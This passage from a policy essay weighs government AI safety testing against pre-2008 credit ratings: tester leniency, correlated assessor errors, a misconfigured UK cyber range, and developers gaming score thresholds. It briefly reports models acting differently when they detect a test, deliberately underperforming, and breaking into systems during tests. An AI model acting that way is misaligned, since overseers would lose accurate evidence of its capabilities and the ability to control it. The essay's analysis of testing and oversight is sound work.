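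No one has the loss records needed to estimate the one in 1,000 either. A third essay from the Institute for Law & AI says early cyber insurance mostly covered data breaches, because state laws required companies to report breaches but not most other attacks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and says insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' defenses. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already asked regulators for permission to limit their coverage of AI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

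Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure against AI disasters instead. Developers of models above a certain size would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run, based mainly on the computing power used. A government can survive losses that would bankrupt an insurer, and a fee based on computing power leaves officials little room to favor a particular company. But if the fee depended on nothing else, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. Adjusting it for safety would require someone to judge how safe each developer is, and that person could be lenient. Private insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms, which give insurers claims to learn from and losses they can afford.

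### How leniency could be detected

One method, based on the bank study, is to have two testers examine the same models on a schedule that neither they nor the developers control, but this would take a lot of data. If two equally strict testers disagreed about ten models, chance alone would make one of them the more lenient on at least six about three-quarters of the time. They would need to disagree about roughly 70 models before chance became an unlikely explanation for a split as uneven as the 62% to 38% among bank supervisors. Developers don't release frontier models fast enough for that, so it would be more practical to compare individual findings, such as vulnerabilities that one tester found and the other missed.

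Another method is to compare a tester's raw results with its final decisions, as Griffin and Tang did for S&P's CDO ratings. For the American cyber tests, a reviewer with security clearance could compare benchmark scores, thresholds and designations over time, and check whether a threshold changed just before a particular company's release. The public is unlikely to see such records soon. In November the administration declined to produce key documents about the testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

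If the models a tester cleared from one country or company later caused serious incidents more often than the other models it cleared, that would also suggest favoritism. But serious incidents may be rare, and this evidence would come only after the harm was done.

Outsiders can check some results sooner. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public parts of CAISI's evaluation. Other testers can also run their own tests on such models, as the UK AISI did with GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. The leading American models can't be downloaded, and CAISI ran its capability tests on versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't use. Favoritism toward American developers would therefore be harder to catch than unfairness to Chinese ones, unless another tester had the same access.

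## Whether one shared test makes AI release decisions safer or more fragile

An assessor with no reason to be lenient can still be wrong, and if every developer follows its verdict, they will all act on the same mistake. Separate assessors avoid that but create more chances for one of them to clear a dangerous model. Which arrangement is safer depends mostly on whether a single release is enough to do the harm or it takes several.

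### Five developers with the same dangerous capability

Suppose five developers have each built a model with the same dangerous capability, and any assessment has a 10% chance of missing it. A developer releases its model if the assessment finds nothing.

Suppose each assessment has a 10% chance of missing the danger. If the five developers rely on independent assessments, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%, and the chance that all five do is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 0.001%. If they all follow one shared assessment, they either all release or all hold back, so both probabilities are 10%.

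The average number of dangerous releases is 0.5 in both cases. Sharing the assessment only changes whether the releases come one at a time or all together.

If one release is enough to cause irreversible harm, the shared assessment is about four times safer. One release could be enough if the model helps amateurs make a dangerous virus, especially if people can download the model, because the developer could never recall it.

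If the harm comes from everyone failing at once, the shared assessment is 10,000 times riskier. The banks of 2008 were closer to this case. The financial system could probably have coped with one large bank misjudging its CDOs, but several made the same mistake. A similar AI risk might be a hidden flaw that lets attackers take control of a model. Hospitals and power companies could replace one flawed model with a competitor's, but they would have no safe alternative if all five models had the flaw.

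If the harm requires two releases, the risk is 8.1% with independent assessments and 10% with a shared one. If it requires three, the risks are 0.9% and 10%. So when the harm depends on a fixed number of releases, sharing an assessment lowers the risk in this example only if one release is enough to cause the harm.

The higher risk from separate decisions is an example of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the curse as a problem for well-meaning people who can each take a step that affects everyone. Whoever judges the step most favorably decides for the whole group, so the group takes harmful steps too often even if nobody is selfish or biased.

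### If the shared test is worse, or developers rely on it too much

When one release is enough for disaster, a shared test can be much less accurate than the developers' own tests and still reduce the risk. Suppose five developers' own tests each miss the danger 10% of the time, independently of one another. Replacing them with a shared test that misses it 30% of the time would still lower the chance of a dangerous release from 41% to 30%. The shared test reduces this risk as long as its miss rate is below 41%. But the chance that all five developers release would also rise to 30%. If the harm requires two releases, the shared test has to be more accurate than the developers' own, with a miss rate below 8.1%.

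These figures assume that every developer obeys the shared verdict. If one developer ignores it and relies on its own assessment, which misses the danger 10% of the time, the chance of at least one release rises from 10% to 19%. The American cyber tests are voluntary and the British institute needs developers' consent, so obedience isn't guaranteed in either case.

The developers could also release a model only if both their own check and the shared test clear it. If all the errors are independent, the chance of at least one release is then 4.1%, and the chance of all five is 0.0001%. Both figures are better than under either arrangement alone. If the developers drop their own checks because they trust the shared test, both figures go back to 10%.

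Even careless checks are worth keeping. If each developer's own check misses the danger half the time, the chance that at least one developer releases is 9.7%, hardly better than with the shared test alone, but the chance that all five release is only 0.3%.

Before 2008, many investors left the analysis to the rating agencies. AI developers know more about their models than those investors knew about mortgage pools, and so far the leading developers have kept running their own tests. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI announced that its own preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

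A developer in a hurry would still find it convenient to treat an official pass as sufficient. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that benchmark scores can in effect become the justification for deploying a system, even when they miss the failures that matter most in practice. A test for one danger, such as the American test for hacking ability, is easy to misread because it doesn't measure any others.

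### How far more assessors help when their errors are related

Separate assessors don't necessarily make independent errors. Suppose n assessors each score how dangerous a model is. Their errors have variance s<sup>2</sup>, and any two assessors' errors have correlation r. The variance of the average score is

s<sup>2</sup>[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding assessors shrinks only the second term in the brackets. With five assessors and no correlation, the variance falls to 0.2s<sup>2</sup>. With a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 0.68s<sup>2</sup>, about the same as with one and a half independent assessors. Even with a thousand assessors, it would stay above 0.6s<sup>2</sup>. Moody's diversity score is based on the same relationship.

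The simplest way to give the errors in the release example a correlation of 0.6 is to assume that all the assessments give the same result 60% of the time, right or wrong, and are independent the rest of the time. The table compares four arrangements. In the last one, five assessors vote and all the developers follow the majority.

| Arrangement | At least one release, independent errors | All five release, independent errors | At least one release, correlation 0.6 | All five release, correlation 0.6 |
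|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer follows its own assessment | 41% | 0.001% | 22% | 6% |
| All follow one shared assessment | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Shared assessment plus each developer's own | 4.1% | 0.0001% | 7.6% | 6% |
| All follow a majority of five assessments | 0.9% | 0.9% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

If one release is enough to cause harm, a majority vote appears to solve the whole problem when errors are independent. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest it as one remedy for the unilateralist's curse. With a correlation of 0.6, it is still the best arrangement for limiting the risk of at least one release, but it removes only about a third of the risk left by a single shared test. None of the four arrangements gets the chance of a joint release below 6%.

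Giving every assessor a veto would be stricter than a vote. If five independent assessors each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, it gets through only 0.001% of the time. But if each also wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, at least one will block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because one mistaken party can stop something that would have benefited everyone. Developers and politicians might not put up with so many false alarms for long.

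### Evidence that AI assessments share errors

Nobody seems to have measured how correlated government testers' errors are. There is good evidence on this for AI models, which testers increasingly use to grade other models' answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them with different designs.

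These shared errors distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It also underrated more accurate models. A tester that uses last year's best model to grade this year's could therefore underestimate the new model's abilities. In tests of hacking or biology, that is more dangerous than overestimating them.

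More recent models share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from one data set, the models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from another, the correlation was 0.60, close to the figure in the table above. By the variance formula, the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. On the first data set, leading models from different companies had about the same error correlation as models from one company, so using judges from several companies didn't help much.

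Agreement between such judges is weak evidence that they are right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they matched the majority view 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together.

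*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the vote was wrong, some model had usually given the correct answer and been outvoted. When one AI tester reports a danger that the others missed, investigating the finding would be wiser than counting votes.

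More independent assessors can be found, but they can be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones, which raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On the same pairs, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

People may be a better complement. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that even an imperfect AI system can be a useful second check on laboratory safety, because it doesn't share people's lapses of attention. The same reasoning supports having people review tests that AI models have graded. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for outside evaluators generally, saying that thousands of people are willing to look for risks and that they are more varied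 than developers' staff and have fewer commercial ties. But they need developers' permission to do the work, and the report discusses a legal safe harbor to protect them.

Government testers also share tools. UK AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which includes tools for having models grade other models, and has published dozens of ready-made tests, according to its own list of its work. It has tested models jointly with its American counterpart since 2024, and an international network of testers met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common best practice. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which language models simulated GPT-6 Astra's whole environment.

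Sharing software and tests saves money and lets testers check each other's work. Public tools also let outsiders find mistakes. But two testers that use the same ones may agree only because both have the same flaw.

Limits on computing power are a likely source of shared error. Standard tests cap how much computing an AI agent can use on a task, and UK AISI found that raising the caps changed both the measured capability and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. If every tester uses a similar cap, they will all underestimate any model that could do more for an attacker with more computing power.

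Testers have little choice about some of these limits. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often have to share a single access point that limits each tester's use. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which could skew all its testers' results in the same direction.

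The studies of AI judges don't show how closely correlated the errors of whole testing organizations are, because staff at those organizations also read records of what a model did, design new attacks and argue about the results. The British and American testers got very different results on the same models, which suggests that they don't miss all the same things. A correlation of 0.6 is a reasonable guess for panels of AI graders, but it may be too high for testers that work separately.

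Common methods can hurt some people without doing great harm overall. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen AI model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. But *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a mathematical study of a similar hiring market, concludes that the loss to overall welfare is limited and doesn't seem grave. When one applicant loses a job, another gets it, but nothing comparable offsets the harm when every AI tester misses the same danger.

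### A mistake in a test that others relied on

In December 2026, a mistake by AISI, the British institute, affected a result that other organizations were already using. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had not deliberately left a way in.

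A router in the test network was set up incorrectly. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a model could fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network. It could then reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though it still had no login details. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the test will separate attacks that start outside the network from those that start with a foothold inside.

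*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" by devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. The router mistake weakens the evidence that these models can do this, because they skipped part of the start of the attack.

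The mistake probably doesn't overturn the conclusion. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt on the same network, so the newer models are clearly more capable. OpenAI had also based its rating on its own tests. If the British test had been the only evidence, there would have been less reason to be confident that the rating was still right after the correction.

A second outside tester, the security firm Irregular, got somewhat different results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the firm's "Hard" challenges but none of its "Elite" ones. These challenges involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, so the findings don't contradict the British result, but they are a reason to ask how much that result depended on the particular network.

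Readers can weigh all this because the institute found its mistake and published it. If the same mistake happened in the classified American test, outsiders would probably never know. The router mistake made the models look more dangerous, and people tend to examine alarming results closely. It is easier to overlook a mistake that makes a model look harmless. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so even its failures don't prove it was incapable.

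### How a tester would learn that it was wrong

Borrowers' monthly payments gave the rating agencies regular feedback, and evidence of their error appeared before most of the losses. Feedback can also mislead, as the agencies' excellent early record on AAA mortgage securities did.

An AI tester that misses a catastrophic capability may get no warning before the catastrophe. If one in ten of the models it examines is dangerous, and it misses the danger in 10% of those, it would wrongly clear one model in 100. It would have to examine about 300 models to have a 95% chance of making at least one such mistake, and it would learn of the mistake only if someone used the capability. Ten years without an incident would therefore be weak evidence that the tester was reliable.

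Less severe dangers do provide feedback. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Patients fell ill often enough for doctors and researchers to discover the problem. Hacking incidents are also common enough to learn from. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. The break-in showed that the test was dangerous, but it didn't cause a catastrophe.

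Testers could make more use of incidents like these. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 safety benchmarks and found that their results had not been checked against data on real incidents. Such checks would be slow to reveal anything about the rarest dangers, but they could show which tests fail to predict ordinary ones.

Disagreement between testers can reveal a mistake before it does harm, but a single shared test can't produce disagreement. In the example with five independent assessments, if at least one misses the danger, another will almost certainly catch it, and the conflicting results will show that somebody is wrong. With an error correlation of 0.6, all five miss the danger together in about 27% of the cases where any of them does, so most mistakes would still produce conflicting results.

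Conflicting results help only if people can see them. S&P and Moody's published matching CDO ratings, which hid how much their models disagreed. AI testers would hide the same kind of warning if they settled their differences privately and announced one verdict.

Testers can also get feedback on their methods by planting a danger and seeing whether anyone finds it. UK AISI has done this to compare ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. Testers could also retest models that passed in earlier years, using better methods and more computing power, to see how often the original tests missed something. Neither approach covers dangers that no tester has thought of. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) called it extremely likely that the tests of the time would overlook important threats or fail to bring out a model's full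 abilities.

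## Whether government test results would gain the legal force that ratings had

A bank that held an AAA tranche before 2008 needed little capital for it, whatever the bank thought of the rating. Government tests of AI models have almost no automatic consequences of this kind today. American and British testing is voluntary, the American results are mostly secret, and no capital rule or purchase mandate refers to the tests. The European Commission can restrict a model after evaluating it, but officials have to decide to do so.

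Credit ratings had no legal force at first either. Investors bought them for more than 20 years before regulators first used them in a rule. Regulators then wrote ratings into one rule after another, without planning to make three companies indispensable. AI testing could follow the same path, and some early steps are visible.

### Pressure without a rule

On June 12, 2026, ten days after the president signed the order on cyber testing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the models from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

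*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Conner, Center for American Progress, 2026) bases the charge of de facto licensing on these events. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its product will hesitate to refuse a request. In June, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House had also publicly urged Meta to submit its models.

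This gives the government power over releases, but it isn't hard-wiring. As far as the public record shows, no test score triggered either decision, and officials could have treated an identical model differently. That discretion makes favoritism easy. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a model and denying it to the other. A published rule with automatic consequences would make that harder, so people who object to the present arrangement may end up asking for hard-wiring.

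### Routes to legal force

So far, legal and commercial consequences are attaching to private certificates and companies' own tests faster than to government tests.

| Route | Private or company assessments | Government tests |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from liability | Enacted in a limited form in Connecticut, proposed in a strong form in Ohio | Conceivable |
| Government purchasing | Ordered in California for companies selling AI to the state | Conceivable |
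| Insurance terms | Exist on a small scale | Conceivable |
| Customer contracts | Exist indirectly, through proof of insurance | Conceivable |
| Companies' release policies | Exist | Exist as supporting evidence |
| Early access above a threshold | None | Exists, but voluntary |
| Power to block a release | None | Proposed in the US |

Protection from lawsuits would give developers a strong reason to seek a favorable assessment. Connecticut's pilot, which begins in 2027, offers only a little of it. According to the state legislature's research office, OLR (2026), a developer sued for injury or property damage can show the court its certificate, but only if the harm falls within what the certifier checked. The developer can't use the certificate if it acted recklessly, misled the certifier or ignored a required correction, or if the state brings the case.

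Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in August, would go much further. As CSIS explains, courts would presume that a certified developer was not liable for the kind of harm the certifier had checked for. An injured person would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, misrepresentation or concealment to overcome the presumption.

A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given certified models immunity from injury and property claims, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. The bill became law in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), but apparently without the immunity. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes a voluntary framework for independent assessors and mentions no protection from liability.

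The federal SAFETY Act of 2002 already gives companies some protection from lawsuits if their antiterrorism products pass government vetting. A CSIS paper presents licensed certifiers as the AI version of this scheme. It responds to the comparison with rating agencies by saying that nobody supervised the agencies, whereas certifiers would hold public licenses. But the SEC's recognition of the agencies worked much like a license, and it made their ratings more valuable without making them more accurate. Fathom, the nonprofit behind the certifier model, paid for the paper and, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, hoped to become a certifier itself.

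Government tests could gain force through these private certificates. Connecticut expects applicants to explain how their methods fit with guidance from bodies such as NIST. CSIS wants NIST and CAISI to publish a reference framework that certifiers, insurers and state regulators could adopt in full. If five certifiers adopted the same federal benchmark, a mistake in it would affect every certificate, even if no law required the federal test.

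Purchasing rules could develop in a similar way. Governor Newsom has ordered a certification framework for companies that sell AI to California, which the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) cites as an example of a narrow standard that can shape expectations across a market. At the federal level, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) finds no penalty for staying out of the cyber tests, but warns that developers who do so may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts. A formal requirement would have a precedent in FedRAMP, the program federal agencies use to approve cloud services.

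Some insurers already require a certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures AI products only if they meet its own standard, AIUC-1, which outside evaluators check every quarter. Such policies are still rare and, according to CSIS figures, cover no more than about $50 million per customer. If the larger insurers now trying to exclude AI later decide to cover it, they will want a measure of risk, and an official test result would be a convenient one.

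Contracts would then extend the requirement to companies that never deal with the tester. Businesses routinely refuse suppliers that can't prove they are insured. A hospital might require its software supplier to have insurance, the insurer might require a certificate, and the certifier might rely on a government benchmark. The hospital would depend on a benchmark that no one there had read.

Developers also set conditions for themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses the model against "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra after it triggered the company's safety protocols, then released it about a month later with a warning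 about its hacking ability. The company can also rewrite its policy, so a government test result isn't binding here unless a law or contract makes it so.

The clearest consequence of a government score is that the government gets early access to "covered" models. The order allows up to 30 days of access, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The threshold for coverage may matter less than the order implies, because the NSA wants access to "all" models, according to an August report by DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

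Congress may add a power to block certain models that the government judges unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations over such a bill, in which the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Senator Maria Cantwell has separately proposed a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues expect many other governments to want confidence, too, that a model has passed suitable safety tests before they allow it.

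A test can gain legal force without any new law. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it treats what other companies in the industry do as evidence. Ropes & Gray points out that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards of care once most companies take part. A developer that skipped the government test might then have to explain why in court, and one that passed would cite the result in its defense.

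### How developers would respond to a threshold

Banks designed tranches to just reach AAA because a small improvement in the rating greatly increased what buyers would pay. A threshold for AI models would create the same incentive. Suppose a developer would gain $300 million by releasing a model 30 days earlier, and any model scoring 60 or more on a hacking test has to wait 30 days. Lowering the score from 60 to 59 is worth $300 million to the developer, while lowering it from 80 to 79 is worth nothing.

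The developer in this example wants a low score, because the American test measures a danger. It could train the model to be worse at the tested kind of hacking, or submit the model without tools that it plans to add after release. If the developer were seeking a safety certificate, it would want a high score, and might train the model to refuse the certifier's usual requests without training it to refuse similar ones.

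Keeping the test secret makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because developers can ask whether an unfinished model is covered. Suppose scores on a developer's own hacking test, which run from 0 to 100, closely track scores on the classified one. The developer could submit versions of different strength and use the yes-or-no answers to narrow down the threshold. Each answer could halve the remaining range, so seven would locate the threshold to within about one point. Officials could limit the number of questions, but honest developers would then get less warning.

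Secrecy also favors large developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that had read the unpublished framework were large, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

Repeated testing is another weakness, because every score includes some luck. Suppose a model's true score is 62, the threshold is 60, and test results have a standard deviation of 3. A single test has about a 25% chance of giving a score below the threshold. If the developer can submit three nearly identical versions and release whichever scores lowest, the chance that the released version scored below the threshold rises to about 58%. This resembles rating shopping, even though there is only one tester and it is honest. The tester could prevent it by averaging the scores of similar versions.

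Officials could also make the consequences gradual. If the waiting period rose by one day for each point above 50, up to 30 days at 80, each point would be worth about $10 million in the example instead of $300 million. Developers would have less reason to manipulate a score near any particular value. But the tester would have to review more models and measure their abilities accurately across the whole range instead of only near one threshold.

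### When customers and other agencies stop checking

Customers for AI models have as much reason to rely on an official test result as buyers of AAA bonds had to rely on ratings, since few of them could test a frontier model even if they had the time. They may also read too much into the result, for example by taking a model's absence from the "covered" list as a sign that it is generally safe.

Other public agencies could make the same mistake. A medical regulator might accept a general safety certificate instead of examining how a model performs with patients. Connecticut's rule that certificates carry no weight in state enforcement cases should make this less likely there, because state agencies will still need their own evidence.

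Heavy reliance also makes it dangerous to change a verdict. Suppose thousands of companies use one model, and their insurance requires it to be certified. If the certifier withdrew the certificate, they could all lose their coverage on the same day and rush to replace the model. The certifier might therefore delay withdrawing it, as the rating agencies had reason to delay downgrades that could ruin a company. For AI the delay could be worse, because people might go on using a dangerous model.

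### Where the comparison with ratings fails

A credit rating reduced a bond's credit risk to one grade, which made it easy to write into a rule. AI testers usually report findings about particular dangers. A hospital choosing software to read scans learns almost nothing from the British institute's December results on breaking into company networks, and a legislator couldn't easily turn those results into a general rule about safe models.

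This difference is a choice that officials can reverse. The American designation of a "covered" model is already a yes-or-no verdict, and so is a certificate. Each applies to only some dangers, but people who use it may forget that.

A government can also revise its own test. The NSA can change its benchmark as soon as it finds a flaw, whereas bank regulators couldn't correct Moody's models and could only stop relying on its ratings. But revising a test becomes harder once contracts and insurance policies depend on the results, because more people stand to lose from the change. Government control also doesn't guarantee a strict test. When insurance regulators replaced ratings, the replacement was lenient.

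### Ways to limit reliance, and what they cost

Test results could expire. A bipartisan discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June would require the largest developers to be audited every six months, and would allow extra audits after a serious incident or a major change to a model. Connecticut's certifiers will also need procedures for reassessing a model after a material change. But frequent testing costs money, and if CAISI had to test 20 models every quarter, its whole $10 million budget would come to $125,000 per test. A testing backlog could also leave customers without a valid result through no fault of the developer.

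A tester could publish its findings without a pass mark, as the British institute often does. Readers would have to consider which dangers matter to them, and developers would have no official threshold to aim for. But small customers may not understand the findings, and detailed reports on hacking could help attackers. Customers could also set their own pass marks, as corporate treasurers did when they set minimum ratings that no rule required.

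Legislators could specify that passing a test never reduces a developer's other duties. This would preserve the reasons to keep checking, but developers would gain less from joining a voluntary program. Connecticut's narrow benefit may attract few developers, while Ohio's strong presumption would attract more but leave injured people with a weaker claim.

Such a clause may not be enough by itself. The Comptroller gave bank directors a similar reminder in 1936, and banks still relied on ratings. Someone would need to enforce the clause, for example by penalizing companies that relied on a certificate alone.

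The law could require anyone who uses a test result to meet a legal duty to cite a second kind of evidence too. American banks have worked under a similar rule for bonds since the Dodd-Frank reforms. Records of real incidents would be a good second source, because another benchmark could share the flaws of the first test. Illinois now requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and CSIS proposes a national incident database modeled on the one for aviation. But a new model has no track record, just as the newest subprime loans had none in 2006.

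For new models, the second source could be another assessor. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that adding federally funded research centers to the American tests would take time and resources, but considers this manageable. The centers would need to design some tests of their own, because repeating the NSA's benchmark would mostly catch errors in how the agency applied it.

### Whether a test without consequences is worth having

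All these precautions weaken the effect of a test, and a test that nobody has to act on may change nothing. CSIS makes this criticism of the audit requirements in Illinois and New York. Neither state licenses the auditors or attaches any legal consequence to their findings, so developers may choose their own reviewers and file the paperwork. Examiners' criticism of Washington Mutual before 2008 likewise had no consequences.

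Published findings can still put some pressure on developers. Customers can choose another model, and reporters and legislators can ask why a developer released one with a known flaw. But this pressure works slowly, and a developer racing its competitors may accept some bad publicity. Publication alone would be a poor defense against a model that could cause irreversible harm soon after release.

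However, test results can have real consequences without triggering them automatically. The Senate negotiators' approach would let officials block a model and let its developer challenge them in court. The Center for American Progress similarly wants any restriction to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a vote in Congress to override it. Officials would have to explain what they had relied on besides a score, which was never required under rules that had ratings written into them. The drawback is that a court case could last longer than the model stays at the frontier.

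A sensible compromise would be to make only a short pause automatic. A score above the threshold would delay release for a few weeks while a second assessor examined the model, and officials would then have to publish their reasons for any longer restriction. Developers would still have some reason to aim just below the threshold, but they would gain only a few weeks. For the most dangerous capabilities, that remaining incentive seems acceptable because the pause would not depend on the developer's consent.
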